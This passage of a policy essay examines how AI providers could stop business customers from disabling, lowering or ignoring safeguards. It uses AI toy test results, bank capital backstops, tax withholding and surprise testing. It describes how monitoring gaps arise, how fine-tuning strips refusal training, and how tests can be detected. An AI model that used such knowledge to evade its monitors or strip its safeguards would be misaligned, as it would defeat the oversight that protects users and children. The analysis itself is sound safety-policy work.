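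OpenAI suspended FoloToy within days. It told Fox Business, in *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities*, that its policies prohibit endangering or sexualising minors and apply to every developer, and that "we monitor and enforce them". In this case, according to OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn against AI* (2025), the suspension came after PIRG's report.

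The penalty was limited. FoloToy temporarily stopped selling its AI toys, but its Kumma bear was back on sale by December. AFP reported that the bear now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. PIRG found that Kumma no longer explained how to light matches or talked about fetishes, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*.

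PIRG then signed up as a developer to see what providers ask new customers. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked only for basics such as an email address and a credit card, Landymore reports in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them*. Anthropic also asked whether the product was for minors. PIRG was still able to build a chatbot imitating a children's teddy bear on Anthropic's, Google's and OpenAI's platforms, in less than 15 minutes each, according to NBC News' *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*.

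A prototype that nobody sells may not break any rule, and a provider could still catch a harmful product later from its traffic. OpenAI replied that it runs classifiers to help protect minors. But a provider that doesn't know which customers make toys will find it harder to judge a conversation, because a question about where the knives are could come from an adult who is cooking. Landymore also reports that Google bans developers from using its AI in products for minors, yet PIRG found at least five toys whose sellers claimed to use Gemini. FoloToy still advertised an OpenAI model after the suspension, although OpenAI said it had not restored access. These claims may be false, since naming a well-known model helps sell a toy.

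The toy case supports the second premise because OpenAI left it to toymakers to keep minors safe. It partly supports the third premise but is weaker evidence for the first. Nobody has published what FoloToy would have spent on better protections in 2025, and the company clearly lost sales because of a scandal. It may have misjudged the risk or tested the bear only in short conversations.

### What testers found in 2026

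Outside groups have tested more toys since then.

| Tester and date | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Common Sense Media, January 2026 | AI toys, including ones from Curio, Bondu and Miko | All had protections on sensitive topics, but 27% of outputs were unsuitable for children |
| PIRG, November 2026 | Seven AI toys | Two gave sexually explicit answers and helped researchers find dangerous objects |
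| NBC News, November 2026 | Three AI toys | A plush cat described rape and massacres in detail |

The 27% figure, from Common Sense Media (2026), shows that protections can be in place without being effective. Testers look for weak points, so a child wouldn't necessarily hear something unsuitable in every fourth answer.

By PIRG's second round of tests, Kumma had started cutting off inappropriate conversations, even long ones, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). A plastic rabbit from the company Alilo gave sexually explicit answers for the second year running, although Alilo had promised a "rigorous and detailed review" after the first tests. Between the two rounds, Kumma's maker, FoloToy, had lost its provider, while the press reports mention no such penalty for Alilo. The inequality would predict this difference,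 but two companies are too few to prove much, and Kumma may have improved because it changed models.

The safeguards on the rabbit and on another toy that failed, a stuffed panda from GoLabs, weakened as conversations went on. Long conversations may weaken any model's safeguards, in which case the provider is partly at fault. But Kumma passed the same kind of test, so a toymaker can evidently do better.

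The cat in NBC's test was the Pixie-Paw, whose maker, Contixo, advertised "safe roleplay" for children as young as three (Tangermann (2026), in *AI-Powered “Safe Roleplay” Plushie for Kids Pulled From Shelves*). Contixo says the cat runs on ChatGPT, but nobody has established which model the cat uses, according to Antipov (2026), in *Изнасилования, массовые казни и возрастной ценз от трех лет*. The journalists had asked the cat about historical atrocities, and no published evidence shows a child having such a conversation. Walmart, Target and Macy's said they would stop selling the cat.

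Amazon followed, and by early December it had removed AI toys made by at least eight brands, according to Fairplay, a child advocacy group cited in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026). Brands now need Amazon's approval before selling AI toys there. Losing Amazon in December could hurt a small toymaker far more than losing a model provider, because it can replace the model but not a shop of Amazon's size.

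Retailer approval has its own loopholes. Daily Voice reports that campaigners found more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's American site, and that many listings promoted a toy for three-year-olds but gave its age range as 16 to 18. Sellers may have done this to avoid rules on children's products, which would be regulatory arbitrage, though some may have filled in the form carelessly. Amazon still sells AI companions for adults.

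These tests were possible because anyone can buy a toy and talk to it. Journalists and consumer groups can therefore make detection more likely for a public product, even if the provider sees nothing. But they can't check whether anyone at Fernhill is reading the alerts, so the third premise is weaker for what a customer sells than for what it does internally.

### Which premise fails for which customer

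Rearranging the inequality shows that a customer gains from weakening a safeguard only if the chance of detection is below a threshold. This threshold is the cost saved by weakening the safeguard minus the safeguard's benefit to the customer, all divided by the penalty. The table gives the threshold for four invented cases.

| Customer and safeguard | Cost saved | Own benefit | Penalty | Break-even chance of detection |
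|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, alerts about stolen credentials | $200,000 | $500,000 | $5 million | None: weakening loses money even if nobody notices |
| Same bank, alerts about misuse that harms outsiders | $200,000 | $50,000 | $5 million | 3% |
| Toymaker, tests of long conversations | $200,000 | $50,000 | $300,000 | 50% |
| Start-up selling unrestricted chat, content limits | $400,000 | $10,000 | $300,000 | Over 100%: the penalty never deters |

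The first premise fails for a bank that fears stolen credentials. If the bank has a one-in-ten chance each year of a theft costing $10 million, and reading the alerts would prevent half the loss, reading them is worth $500,000 a year, so the bank has reason to do it even if the provider never checks.

The same bank gains much less from alerts about harm to outsiders, the kind that TD Bank neglected for years. One company may therefore staff one alert queue well and neglect another, and a provider that asks only whether the company has a security team won't notice. A large penalty deters the bank from neglecting these alerts even if detection is unlikely, but only if the provider is willing to impose it on such a valuable customer.

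The toymaker's risk depends largely on outside testers and shops. A 50% chance of detection would be very high for a provider working alone, but it is plausible for a popular toy in the weeks before Christmas. An obscure brand that can reopen under another name is less likely to be caught and faces a smaller penalty.

The start-up is the sceptic's best case. Its users come for conversations that other products refuse, so every limit costs it sales, and most of the harm may fall on other people. Losing its account would cost it $300,000 while it moved to another provider or an open-weight model, but it gains more than that from ignoring the limits for a year. The first and third premises therefore hold for this customer, since no penalty the provider can impose would outweigh that gain. The provider can still make the second premise false by using trained refusals and classifiers that the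 start-up doesn't control.

Fernhill doesn't fit any row of the table, because it would have been better off reading its few alerts but nobody worked that out. A larger penalty would help a customer like this less than having a second person receive the alert, or a phone call when it has gone unopened for a day.

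## Designs that leave the customer less to decide

A provider can reduce customers' chances to weaken a safeguard, whether deliberately or through neglect, instead of relying on penalties. Tax offices, bank regulators and factories have long used such designs, and their results suggest which ones would suit AI.

### Acting before the customer can

Most American employees never hold the money they owe in income tax. Their employer takes it out of their pay, which is called withholding, and reports the wages to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. A bank usually reports the interest it pays a saver but doesn't withhold tax. If householders pay a plumber in cash, often nobody but the plumber reports the payment to the IRS.

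The IRS's *Federal Tax Compliance Research* (2023) estimates how much income people misreport in each situation:

| What the IRS receives from others | Examples | Share of income misreported |
|---|---|---|
| Full reports, and tax withheld | Wages | 1% |
| Full reports, no tax withheld | Pensions, interest, dividends | 6% |
| Some reports | Capital gains, partnership income | 15% |
| Few or no reports | Sole traders' profits, rents, farm income | 55% |

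These rates come from audits of tax returns for 2014 to 2016, adjusted for income the auditors probably missed. An update was due in autumn 2025, but EconoTimes' *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Update Leaves $606 Billion Estimate as Latest* reported on 17 November 2026 that the IRS still hadn't published it.

The table alone doesn't prove that reporting keeps people honest. Sole traders have more complicated accounts than employees, so they make more innocent mistakes, and people who want to hide income may choose to be self-employed. A Danish experiment on a representative sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers offers better evidence (Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues, 2011, *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*). The tax authority thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The next year it sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen taxpayers in both groups.

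The audits found almost no evasion on income that a third party had reported, and a lot on income that only the taxpayer had reported. Earlier audits and threatening letters both led people to declare more self-reported income, but had no effect on income reported by third parties. The researchers randomised the audits and letters, not who reported the income, so the comparison between types of income is observational. But the response to the letters shows that many of these taxpayers could have declared more self-reported income and hadn't, whereas they had little room to underreport income that a third party had already reported to the tax office.

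A classifier that blocks an answer inside the provider's own service is like tax withholding, because the customer never receives the answer. The equivalent of third-party reporting is anything the provider can learn without relying on what the customer tells it. For example, the provider issues the access keys, so it can see whether a customer cancelled a key after a theft alert without reading the customer's text or asking who reviewed the alert.

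The provider could also pause a key itself if nobody responds within 24 hours to an alert that the key is probably stolen. The monitoring at Fernhill flagged the thief on the second day, so this rule would have ended the theft on the third day instead of letting it continue for weeks.

Pausing keys is expensive when the alert is wrong. If a mistaken pause costs Fernhill $2,000 in lost work and a correct one prevents $30,000 of losses to tenants, pausing is worthwhile as long as more than about 6% of unanswered alerts are real. At a hospital where a mistaken pause costs $300,000 and a correct one still prevents $30,000 of losses, about 91% would have to be real. For such customers, the provider could perhaps phone several named people before pausing any keys, or allow separate keys for critical systems.

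Tax withholding works well for wages because the employer knows exactly what it paid. Nobody withholds tax on a self-employed plumber's profit, since only the plumber knows what the van and pipes cost. AI providers also lack some of the facts they need. A provider can recognise a request for help with a nerve agent, but it can't tell from a letter whether a landlord really has a new bank account. Some employers also avoid withholding by calling their employees contractors, just as an AI customer can move its work to a service with lighter rules.

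### Settings that only tighten

Many customers have good reasons to adjust a safeguard, and a provider that fixes every setting will annoy them. A one-way setting lets them adjust the safeguard in one direction only.

OutSystems, which sells software for building applications and AI agents, lets a customer's administrator set a baseline for each stage of a project (development, testing and live use). The baseline applies to every agent running at that stage, and developers cannot switch it off. If a developer chooses a different setting for an agent, the stricter of the two applies. For example, an agent that finds personal information can log it, mask it or block it, in increasing order of strictness. If the baseline requires masking, a developer can choose blocking but not logging. The system shows developers the combined result.

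In Microsoft Foundry, an agent's own filters replace the model's, so a developer who adds a filter to an agent can accidentally lose one set on the model. If software instead always applies the stricter setting, adding a layer can't weaken the others.

Microsoft also lets a customer's administrators impose minimum controls on all their developers. AWS similarly lets a company enforce Bedrock Guardrails across its accounts from a central one. At a bank with 200 development teams, for example, the security department would no longer have to check 200 configurations.

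But in all these products the administrator works for the customer. The setting stops a developer from overruling the security department, but does nothing if the security department sets a low baseline. At a firm of Fernhill's size, the administrator and the developer may be the same person. To protect outsiders from the customer, the provider would have to set the minimum baseline and let the customer's administrators and developers only add to it.

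Minimum wages work this way. American states can set a higher minimum than the federal one, and employers can pay more than either, but no employer covered by the law may pay less. However, the federal minimum stayed at $7.25 an hour for many years after 2009 while prices rose, which shows that a one-way setting protects people only if somebody keeps the baseline high enough. There is much less evidence for these settings than for withholding. OutSystems, for instance, doesn't report how often developers try to go below the baseline or whether the number of incidents changed.

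A one-way setting also requires everyone to agree on which direction is safer. Blocking personal information is clearly stricter than logging it, but the safer direction for an alert threshold is less clear. Suppose a monitor flags 60% of misuse and staff properly review 90% of the flags, so 54% of misuse gets a proper review. A customer then tightens the monitor to flag 90% of misuse, which produces so many false alarms that staff can properly review only 30% of the flags. Now only 27% of misuse gets a proper review. A one-way setting would allow this change and might prevent the customer from reversing it.

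Storage periods have a similar problem. A provider could require customers to keep logs for at least 30 days. Longer storage helps investigators, but it also leaves more of the tenants' private details for a thief to find.

Customers should at least be able to return to the baseline after trying stricter settings. Otherwise, cautious customers would avoid experimenting. Customers also need a way to report a baseline that wrongly blocks their work, which means the provider must again consider exemptions.

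### A second limit that ignores the first

Sometimes the customer has to do the measuring because it knows the most. Banks know their borrowers better than any regulator, so from 2007 the Basel II rules let them use their own models to calculate how much capital they needed. A model estimated the chance that a borrower would default within a year, and the bank had to hold more capital if the estimate was higher. Supervisors had to approve every model before a bank could use it for this.

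In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2021), Behn, Haselmann and Vig tested these estimates in Germany, where large banks moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time. For several years, each bank's estimates determined how much capital it needed for some loans but not for others. The researchers could therefore find firms that had borrowed from two banks, only one of which needed more capital if it gave the firm a high estimate. Both banks were estimating the firm's chance of defaulting in the coming year.

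Where capital requirements depended on the estimated default rates, the estimates were 22% to 29% lower. For a typical borrower, that reduced the capital required by 12.5% to 17.5%. The estimates were also below actual default rates, and using the actual rates would have raised the capital required for these loans by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

The banks seem to have known that the loans were riskier than they reported, because they charged higher interest on them than on loans outside the new system. Risk estimates were also lower at banks short of capital, even for the same firm in the same year. Behn and colleagues do not accuse anyone of fraud, and they found no significant change in a bank's estimate for an existing borrower when the loan moved to the new system. The underestimates were worst for new loans, which suggests that the rule changed how well the models worked without anyone falsifying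 a number. Supervisors were poorly placed to notice, since they checked models one at a time and couldn't see what interest the banks charged.

Regulators responded with backstops, cruder limits that apply whatever the bank's model produces. The Basel Committee's *Finalising Basel III* (2017) describes two. The output floor prevents a bank's own models from bringing its total risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of the figure from a standard method, in which regulators decide how risky each kind of asset is. The leverage ratio requires capital of at least 3% of the bank's total exposure, regardless of risk.

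The table shows how they work for two invented banks, using the Basel minimum of 6% for this type of capital and leaving out the extra buffers that real banks need.

| | Bank A | Bank B |
|---|---|---|
| Total exposures | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| Risk-weighted assets, standard method | $80 billion | $40 billion |
| Risk-weighted assets, bank's own models | $40 billion | $30 billion |
| Capital required by the models alone | $2.4 billion | $1.8 billion |
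| Capital required with the output floor | $3.48 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Capital required by the leverage ratio | $3 billion | $3 billion |
| Capital the bank must hold | $3.48 billion | $3 billion |

Bank A's models halve its measured risk, so the output floor applies. The floor doesn't affect Bank B, because its models roughly agree with the standard method. If the models and the standard method are both wrong about Bank B's assets, the leverage ratio still requires it to hold $3 billion in capital.

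A drawback of the leverage ratio is that it gives Bank B a reason to buy riskier assets, since the bank could raise its risk-weighted assets from $30 billion to $50 billion without needing more capital. A backstop works best if the finer rule still decides the outcome most of the time.

Backstops can also have little effect on total capital requirements. The Basel Committee expects all its final reforms together to raise them by 2.1%, based on 84 large international banks at the end of 2024 (*Basel III reforms expected to lift large bank capital requirements by 2.1%*). Backstops are also slow to take effect. The committee planned to phase in the output floor from 2022. The EU's rules took effect in January 2025 and Britain's general start date is January 2027, according to Regnology, which sells reporting software to banks. American regulators withdrew their 2023 plan and proposed a new one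 in March 2026 (R Street Institute, *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update*). In May, Bautzer and Wilkes (2026) noted in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal* that the new plan had no deadline, which makes it hard for banks' risk teams to get money to prepare.

### What a floor on AI monitoring would measure

A floor on AI monitoring should be based on something the provider can count without the customer's help. Coverage is the best candidate, because providers charge by the amount of text and so know how much each customer sends. If the provider or cloud platform also runs the monitor, it can compare the amount of text monitored with the amount billed. A rule might require the two to match to within 5%. This would catch a customer whose storage had accidentally stopped sending text to the monitor. A similar comparison would have exposed the gap at TD Bank.

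A rule like the output floor could apply to customers that rank their own alerts. Suppose the provider's standard method marks 100 alerts as serious, but the customer's software, which is better suited to its business, marks only 30 for human review. With a floor of 72.5%, the customer would still have to review 73. It could use its knowledge of the business to reduce the work, but not to eliminate nearly all of it.

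The leverage ratio's counterpart would be a cap on each key's daily use, regardless of what the monitoring finds. The cap would limit a thief who uses a stolen key to run thousands of tasks. It would not stop Fernhill's thief, who needed only a few dozen letters, and it could block a legitimate customer during its busiest week.

All these floors set minimum quantities. The customer could meet the floor of 73 reviews by paying the contractor described earlier to close alerts without investigating them. A floor on coverage is harder to meet without doing the work, because the monitor has to process the text. Banks kept some assets, such as the 364-day credit lines, out of the totals that regulators counted, so the definition of "all traffic" would need care. If it left out temporary zero-retention workspaces, for example, a customer could meet the floor while half its requests went unmonitored.

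### Safeguards inside the model

Governments tax alcoholic drinks heavily but let factories buy alcohol for solvents untaxed, as long as the supplier adds something that makes it unfit to drink. The added chemical stays in the alcohol wherever it goes, so the tax office doesn't have to follow every barrel and the factory has nothing to configure.

During Prohibition, American bootleggers hired chemists to remove the poisons that made industrial alcohol undrinkable. The government ordered stronger poisons, and people died from drinking alcohol that still contained them. This historical case doesn't measure the effect, but it shows that a built-in safeguard works much better against people who use a product as sold than against people who can reprocess it.

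AI customers can fine-tune a model, which means continuing its training on new examples. Most do so for ordinary reasons, such as teaching the model a house style. Providers can build safeguards into a model in two main ways, and fine-tuning affects them differently.

Refusal training teaches a model not to use information it has learned, but further training can undo this. Ansari concludes that fine-tuning can remove such internal safeguards, while controls outside the model, such as the provider's checks on requests, can survive it.

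The other approach is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models from scratch after filtering out text related to biological weapons. These models withstood far more fine-tuning intended to teach them the subject than models with safeguards added after training did, and their unrelated abilities did not noticeably suffer. The models were small compared with the leading commercial ones. They could also use dangerous information if someone included it in a request, so filtering doesn't replace checks on requests.

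These results favour combining the two kinds of control where the provider runs the model. If a customer fine-tunes a model on the provider's own service, the provider can inspect the training examples, test the result and keep its classifiers around the adapted version. If the customer runs an open-weight model on its own machines, only the safeguards inside the model remain. Filtering is most valuable there because it is the safeguard most likely to last.

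Filtering training data blocks good uses along with bad ones when both need the same knowledge. A model trained without material on software flaws couldn't help anyone exploit them, but it couldn't help a hospital repair them either. The provider couldn't exempt the hospital by changing a setting, because the model would still lack the knowledge. Exemptions are difficult even when a model has the knowledge but is trained to refuse, so OpenAI's cyber programme offers a separately trained model for advanced work. Maintaining several models costs more than maintaining several settings, and correcting a filtering mistake may require retraining a model.

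The approach does almost nothing to prevent ordinary fraud, because no provider could remove a model's ability to write a polite letter about a change of bank account without making the model useless to Fernhill.

### Removing the reason to weaken it

Many factory machines have a guard with an interlock, a device that stops the machine when somebody opens the guard. The guard protects the person using the machine, who could lose a hand without it. Even so, *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, a survey of metalworking firms published in 2006 by the federation of Germany's industrial accident insurers, estimated that people had permanently or temporarily disabled about 37% of the protective devices on the machines.

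The figure is based on estimates by people who work in safety, covers one industry and is now twenty years old. Even half that share would be remarkable for a safeguard that protects its own user. Workers usually had practical reasons. Someone setting up a machine or clearing a fault may need to watch it moving, and a guard that stops the machine makes that job slow or impossible.

ISO 14119, the international standard for interlocks, makes this the responsibility of the machine's designer. Under the standard, the designer should first work out whether people will have a motive to defeat the guard, and remove or reduce that motive if possible. Further measures to make the guard harder to defeat are needed only if some motive remains. The standard includes a worksheet for the first step, where the designer records whether each task, such as setting up, cleaning or finding a fault, would be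 faster, easier or more precise without the guard.

The usual remedy is a special operating mode that lets a worker open the guard while setting up the machine, but runs the machine slowly and only while the worker holds down a control. This is a little more dangerous than running the machine with the guard closed, but far safer than running it with a guard that someone has disabled and forgotten to restore.

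An AI provider could fill in a similar worksheet for its customers:

| Customer's task | Why the safeguard gets in the way | How the provider could reduce the motive |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing alerts | Most are false alarms | Group related alerts and show why each one fired |
| Handling confidential files | The provider's staff may read them | Let the customer's own cleared staff do the review |
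| Repairing software | A classifier blocks harmless fixes | Improve the classifier, and offer a quick route to a human decision |
| Testing a new product | Filters interrupt every trial run | Provide a test area with no real users or live data |

Providers already do some of this. Enterprise Frontier Safeguards removes the second reason, and Anthropic's August update to Fable 5's biology safeguards reduced the mistaken blocking that might have sent scientists to another model.

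The inequality from the previous section shows the effect of better alerts. The software company gained by neglecting its alerts unless the chance of a penalty was at least 15%. If better alerts reduce the yearly cost of reading them from $200,000 to $80,000, the break-even chance falls to 3%. Without better alerts, the provider would have to raise the penalty from $1 million to $5 million to get the same result. If reading the alerts cost less than the $50,000 they are worth to the company, reading them would be worthwhile even if nobody ever checked. Alerts that are cheaper to read would also help a customer like Fernhill that never does this calculation.

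This approach fails when the customer wants what the safeguard prevents, as the start-up selling unrestricted chat does. Providers can also go too far in reducing false alarms. The easiest way to reduce them is to flag less, which makes customers happier but may let more misuse through. A special mode can also become the normal one if nobody limits its use, as when a factory leaves a machine in its set-up mode all day to save time.

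### Combining the designs

The table shows how well each of the five designs works against the three ways a customer can weaken a safeguard. Fernhill's failure belongs in the last column, where one-way settings don't help and backstops help only a little. A firm like Fernhill needs either a provider that acts on unanswered alerts or alerts that take so little effort to answer that somebody does.

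| Design | Stopping the safeguard | Lowering it | Ignoring its output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider acts within the request | Prevents it while traffic passes through the provider | Prevents it if the provider sets the threshold | Prevents it only if the provider also acts on alerts |
| One-way setting | Prevents it if the baseline requires the safeguard | Prevents it below the baseline | No effect |
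| Backstop | Exposes gaps in coverage or limits the damage | Limits how far the customer can go | Can require a number of reviews, but not careful ones |
| Safeguard inside the model | Strong on a hosted model; weaker if the customer can retrain it | The same | Leaves no alert to ignore, though the customer can try another model |
| Removing the motive | Less likely, unless the customer wants the misuse | Less likely, with the same exception | Less likely, even where the provider can't see |

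## Designs that judge by purpose and results

A provider can't use settings to control who at a customer reads the alerts or how seriously they take the job. But it can judge the customer's arrangements afterwards by what they were for and whether they worked. Tax authorities have long judged companies this way, and some new AI laws take the same approach.

### Ignoring deals that only save tax

A general anti-avoidance rule lets a tax authority refuse a tax benefit even to someone who followed the wording of every specific rule. The American version is the economic substance doctrine, which judges developed over decades and Congress wrote into the tax code in 2010. Where the doctrine is relevant, a deal counts only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position, apart from the effect on federal income tax, and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose for it other than that effect.

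The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied the doctrine in April 2026 in *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America* (2026). Liberty Global, an American telecoms company, sold its stake in a Belgian company to its British parent at a gain of $2.4 billion. It could treat the gain as a dividend as long as the Belgian company had enough earnings, and a 2017 law let it deduct foreign dividends. More earnings therefore meant less tax on the sale. Liberty would normally have owed tax on those earnings too, but that tax applied only if an American shareholder still owned the company on the last day of the tax year.

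The plan, called Project Soy, took four days in December 2018. In the first three steps, Liberty created $4.8 billion of earnings on paper by reorganising its Belgian companies and having one issue certificates to another. In the fourth, on 28 December, it sold the stake. It later sued for a refund of almost $110 million.

Liberty admitted that the first three steps failed both tests. It argued that the doctrine didn't apply because Liberty had followed the tax code to the letter and some of the steps were basic business transactions, such as forming a company. The court rejected the argument and treated the four steps as one deal. If an ordinary step could protect a whole scheme, advisers would add one to every scheme. Without the first three steps there were no artificial earnings, so the gain was taxable.

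The Treasury had also tried to close the gap with a regulation backdated to January 2018, but a lower court struck it down because the Treasury hadn't consulted the public first. The broad standard caught a scheme that the specific rule had failed to stop.

The drawback of this approach is uncertainty. One of the three judges dissented, writing that the majority had given the government a "blank check" to attack any transaction it disliked. In August the Tenth Circuit declined to rehear the case over the dissent of three judges, who cited a 2025 Tax Court decision that requires courts to decide whether the doctrine is relevant before applying the two tests. The law firm Davis Polk, in *Divided 10th Circuit affirms district court economic substance doctrine*, criticizes the ruling for giving no meaningful guidance. Liberty's admissions also made the case unusually easy, and few AI customers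 would make similar admissions.

Covington's *Tenth Circuit Grants US Win on Economic Substance* (2026) warns companies about the penalties, which apply even to a taxpayer who relied on professional advice in good faith. The rate is 20% of the unpaid tax, or 40% if the taxpayer didn't disclose the deal.

General anti-avoidance rules seem to reduce tax avoidance. *The General Anti-Avoidance Rule* (Cowx and Kerr, 2024) compared companies in countries that adopted or strengthened such a rule with companies elsewhere, before and after the change. Avoidance fell, most of all among companies that had avoided the most tax and in countries where the taxpayer bears the burden of proof. *The effect of the general anti-avoidance rule on corporate tax avoidance* (Leung, Richardson and Taylor, 2019) found a similar fall among 517 Chinese companies after 2008, but China introduced its rule alongside a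 wider tax reform. Other governments may also adopt these rules as part of a general crackdown, so the rules probably caused only part of the fall.

### Terms written by purpose

A provider could add a similar clause to its terms: "We will treat an arrangement as a breach if it does nothing to stop misuse and exists mainly to satisfy these terms." This would cover the contractor Fernhill might pay to close alerts without authority to act on them. The contractor would stop no misuse, and Fernhill would have no reason to pay for the work except to satisfy the terms.

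The bank that lets only two lawyers open its logs is harder to judge, because confidentiality is a real purpose. The bank has the evidence of why it set the limit, so it makes sense for the bank to carry the burden of proof. Cowx and Kerr also found the largest effect when the burden was placed this way.

The clause should apply to a customer's whole set-up, as the court looked at Project Soy as a whole. A workspace without data storage, a weaker content filter and a shared mailbox for alerts may each be acceptable alone, but together they could leave nobody able to notice misuse.

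A purpose clause doesn't help with neglect. Nobody at Fernhill arranged for the alerts to go unread, so there was no arrangement to judge. The terms also need to require a result, such as being able to cancel a stolen key within one day. Fernhill would have failed that requirement whatever it had intended.

### A duty to report

Since 2004, British law has required promoters of certain tax avoidance schemes to describe them to the tax authority, HMRC. HMRC gives each scheme a number, which its users must put on their tax returns. This lets HMRC learn about a scheme early, rather than years later through audits.

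The National Audit Office's 2012 review, *Tax avoidance*, credits the disclosure regime with helping HMRC initiate 93 changes to tax law. Large accountancy firms had also become less active in selling schemes, but the trade had moved to small specialist advisers, and the National Audit Office found that HMRC could not make the determined ones disclose. Promoters were still disclosing more than 100 new schemes a year, and there was no sign that fewer people were using them.

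Disclosures of tax avoidance schemes fell from 587 in 2004/05 to 77 in the year to September 2013, according to Pinsent Masons' *Tax avoidance scheme disclosures at record low* (2013). By June 2023 there had been none since January 2021, according to Hubbard's *This week's opinion* (2023). The fall could mean fewer schemes or less honest reporting. The UK government estimates that schemes sold to individuals now cost about £0.5 billion in lost tax, less than they once did, so the market has probably shrunk. Hubbard thinks the disclosure rules are only one reason for this.

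A newer British rule is closer to what an AI provider would need, because it requires businesses to report on themselves. Since April 2022, large businesses have had to tell HMRC when they take an uncertain position on the tax they owe. In the first two years, they reported positions that HMRC hadn't known about, with a median value of £15 million, though there were few reports to study.

An AI provider already knows the settings that it hosts. A useful report would cover what it can't see:

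- who reads the alerts, and who replaces them when they are away
- how long the customer keeps its logs
- what the customer's software does after a refusal or a filter failure

Fernhill would have had to update its report when its engineer changed teams in March. If it had forgotten, the provider could have found out by phoning the person named in the report. Consultants who install the same set-up for many customers should report as well, since one report could reveal a weakness at hundreds of firms. The provider could also copy the American penalty by treating a hidden arrangement more harshly than a disclosed one.

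Providers mostly ask such questions when a customer applies for an exemption, as Anthropic does in its cyber programme. Customers that don't apply usually don't have to report anything. The British experience suggests that a wider duty to report would work well on respectable firms but badly on those with something to hide, which is a reason to combine it with tests.

### Tests without warning

Consumer groups found the faults in AI toys by buying them and talking to them. A provider could do the same with any public product built on its model, using ordinary accounts that the customer can't recognise as the provider's. Secrecy is important because a customer who can spot a test could apply the safeguards only while it lasts. Volkswagen did something similar when it sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and cut pollution only during them.

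The number of tests matters too. Suppose a toy says something unsuitable in one long conversation out of 50. Ten test conversations would miss the fault 82% of the time, and 100 would miss it 13% of the time. Another AI model can play the child, so 100 conversations needn't cost much.

A provider needs a different method to test the work done inside a customer's offices. It could issue a dummy access key, send the customer a realistic alert that someone has stolen the key, and time how long the customer takes to cancel it. The provider wouldn't have to read the customer's text or rely on the customer's own account.

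If the provider tested a random 5% of customers each month, a customer would have a 46% chance of being tested at least once in a year. The software company in the earlier example gained by leaving its alerts unread unless the chance of a penalty was at least 15%. Monthly testing would raise the chance to that level even if the provider penalised only a third of the companies that failed.

No major provider appears to publish figures on tests of its customers' products. OpenAI suspended the teddy bear's maker only after outsiders published their results.

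### Penalties short of closing the account

Closing an account is so severe a penalty that a provider may rarely use it, and customers will notice. To a calculating customer, a 1% chance of a closure that costs $1 million is an expected loss of $10,000. A 50% chance of losing an exemption worth $100,000 is an expected loss of $50,000, so the milder penalty deters more.

A graduated scale might look like this:

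| What the provider finds | Response |
|---|---|
| The customer misses a test alert | A warning, and a second named contact |
| It misses another within six months | The provider's staff review the alerts at the customer's expense |
| It keeps failing, or its report was false | Loss of exemptions and of the newest models |
| It still doesn't respond, or takes part in the misuse | Closure of the account |

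An emergency would justify skipping steps. A stolen key needs pausing on the first day, whatever the customer's record.

Parts of this scale exist. Anthropic issues warnings, Microsoft can limit access, and AWS can suspend customers who don't answer its questions. Few figures are available. About 3% of appeals against Anthropic's bans in the second half of 2025 succeeded, but individuals probably hold most of the accounts. Counts of warnings, lost exemptions and closures among business customers would be far more useful.

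A legal penalty isn't enough if it is rarely imposed. British law lets HMRC fine those who enable abusive tax schemes, but TaxWatch's *Closing in on promoters of marketed tax avoidance* (2025) reports that HMRC imposed fewer than five such fines, and possibly none, in each of four recent years. Penalties for failing to disclose a scheme used to need a tribunal's approval, according to LexisNexis' *Disclosure of tax avoidance schemes*. Since March 2026, HMRC has been able to impose them directly.

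### What EU law requires

A provider's terms are a private contract, and the law can require more than they do. The EU's AI Act has applied to providers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those duties since August 2026, according to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act*. The EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) then delayed some of the act's other duties and added new bans.

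| Who | Main duties | Apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Providers of general-purpose models | Technical documentation, information for firms that build on the model, a copyright policy, a summary of training data | 2 August 2025 |
| Providers of models with "systemic risk" | Also notify the Commission, and assess and reduce those risks | 2 August 2025 |
| Firms that sell or use AI systems | Tell people when they are dealing with AI, and label deepfakes | 2 August 2026 |
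| Firms whose systems generate text, images, audio or video | Mark the output as artificial | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on sale |
| Firms that sell or use systems for sensitive purposes, such as hiring | Risk management, human oversight, record-keeping | 2 December 2027 |
| The same, for AI in regulated products | The same | 2 August 2028 |

EU law will require the deployer of a high-risk system to monitor it and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Those duties would have made a big difference at Fernhill, but a tool for drafting rent reminders is unlikely to count as high-risk, so Fernhill would probably still have been free to delete its logs and ignore its alerts.

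The new bans, which apply from 2 December 2026, come closer to judging systems by their results. They cover systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people who haven't consented. A firm may not sell a system intended to produce such material. It also may not sell one that can foreseeably and repeatably produce it, unless the system has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards that reliably prevent this. According to the law's introductory notes, adequate safeguards match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the harm or sufficiently reduce it, so having a filter is not enough by itself.

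A customer that sells an image app must meet this test itself, because the act treats it as the provider of a system. An organisation that merely uses the app breaks the ban only if it does so to make the forbidden material. The law judges sellers largely by results and users by purpose, which is sensible because users have little control over how an app works.

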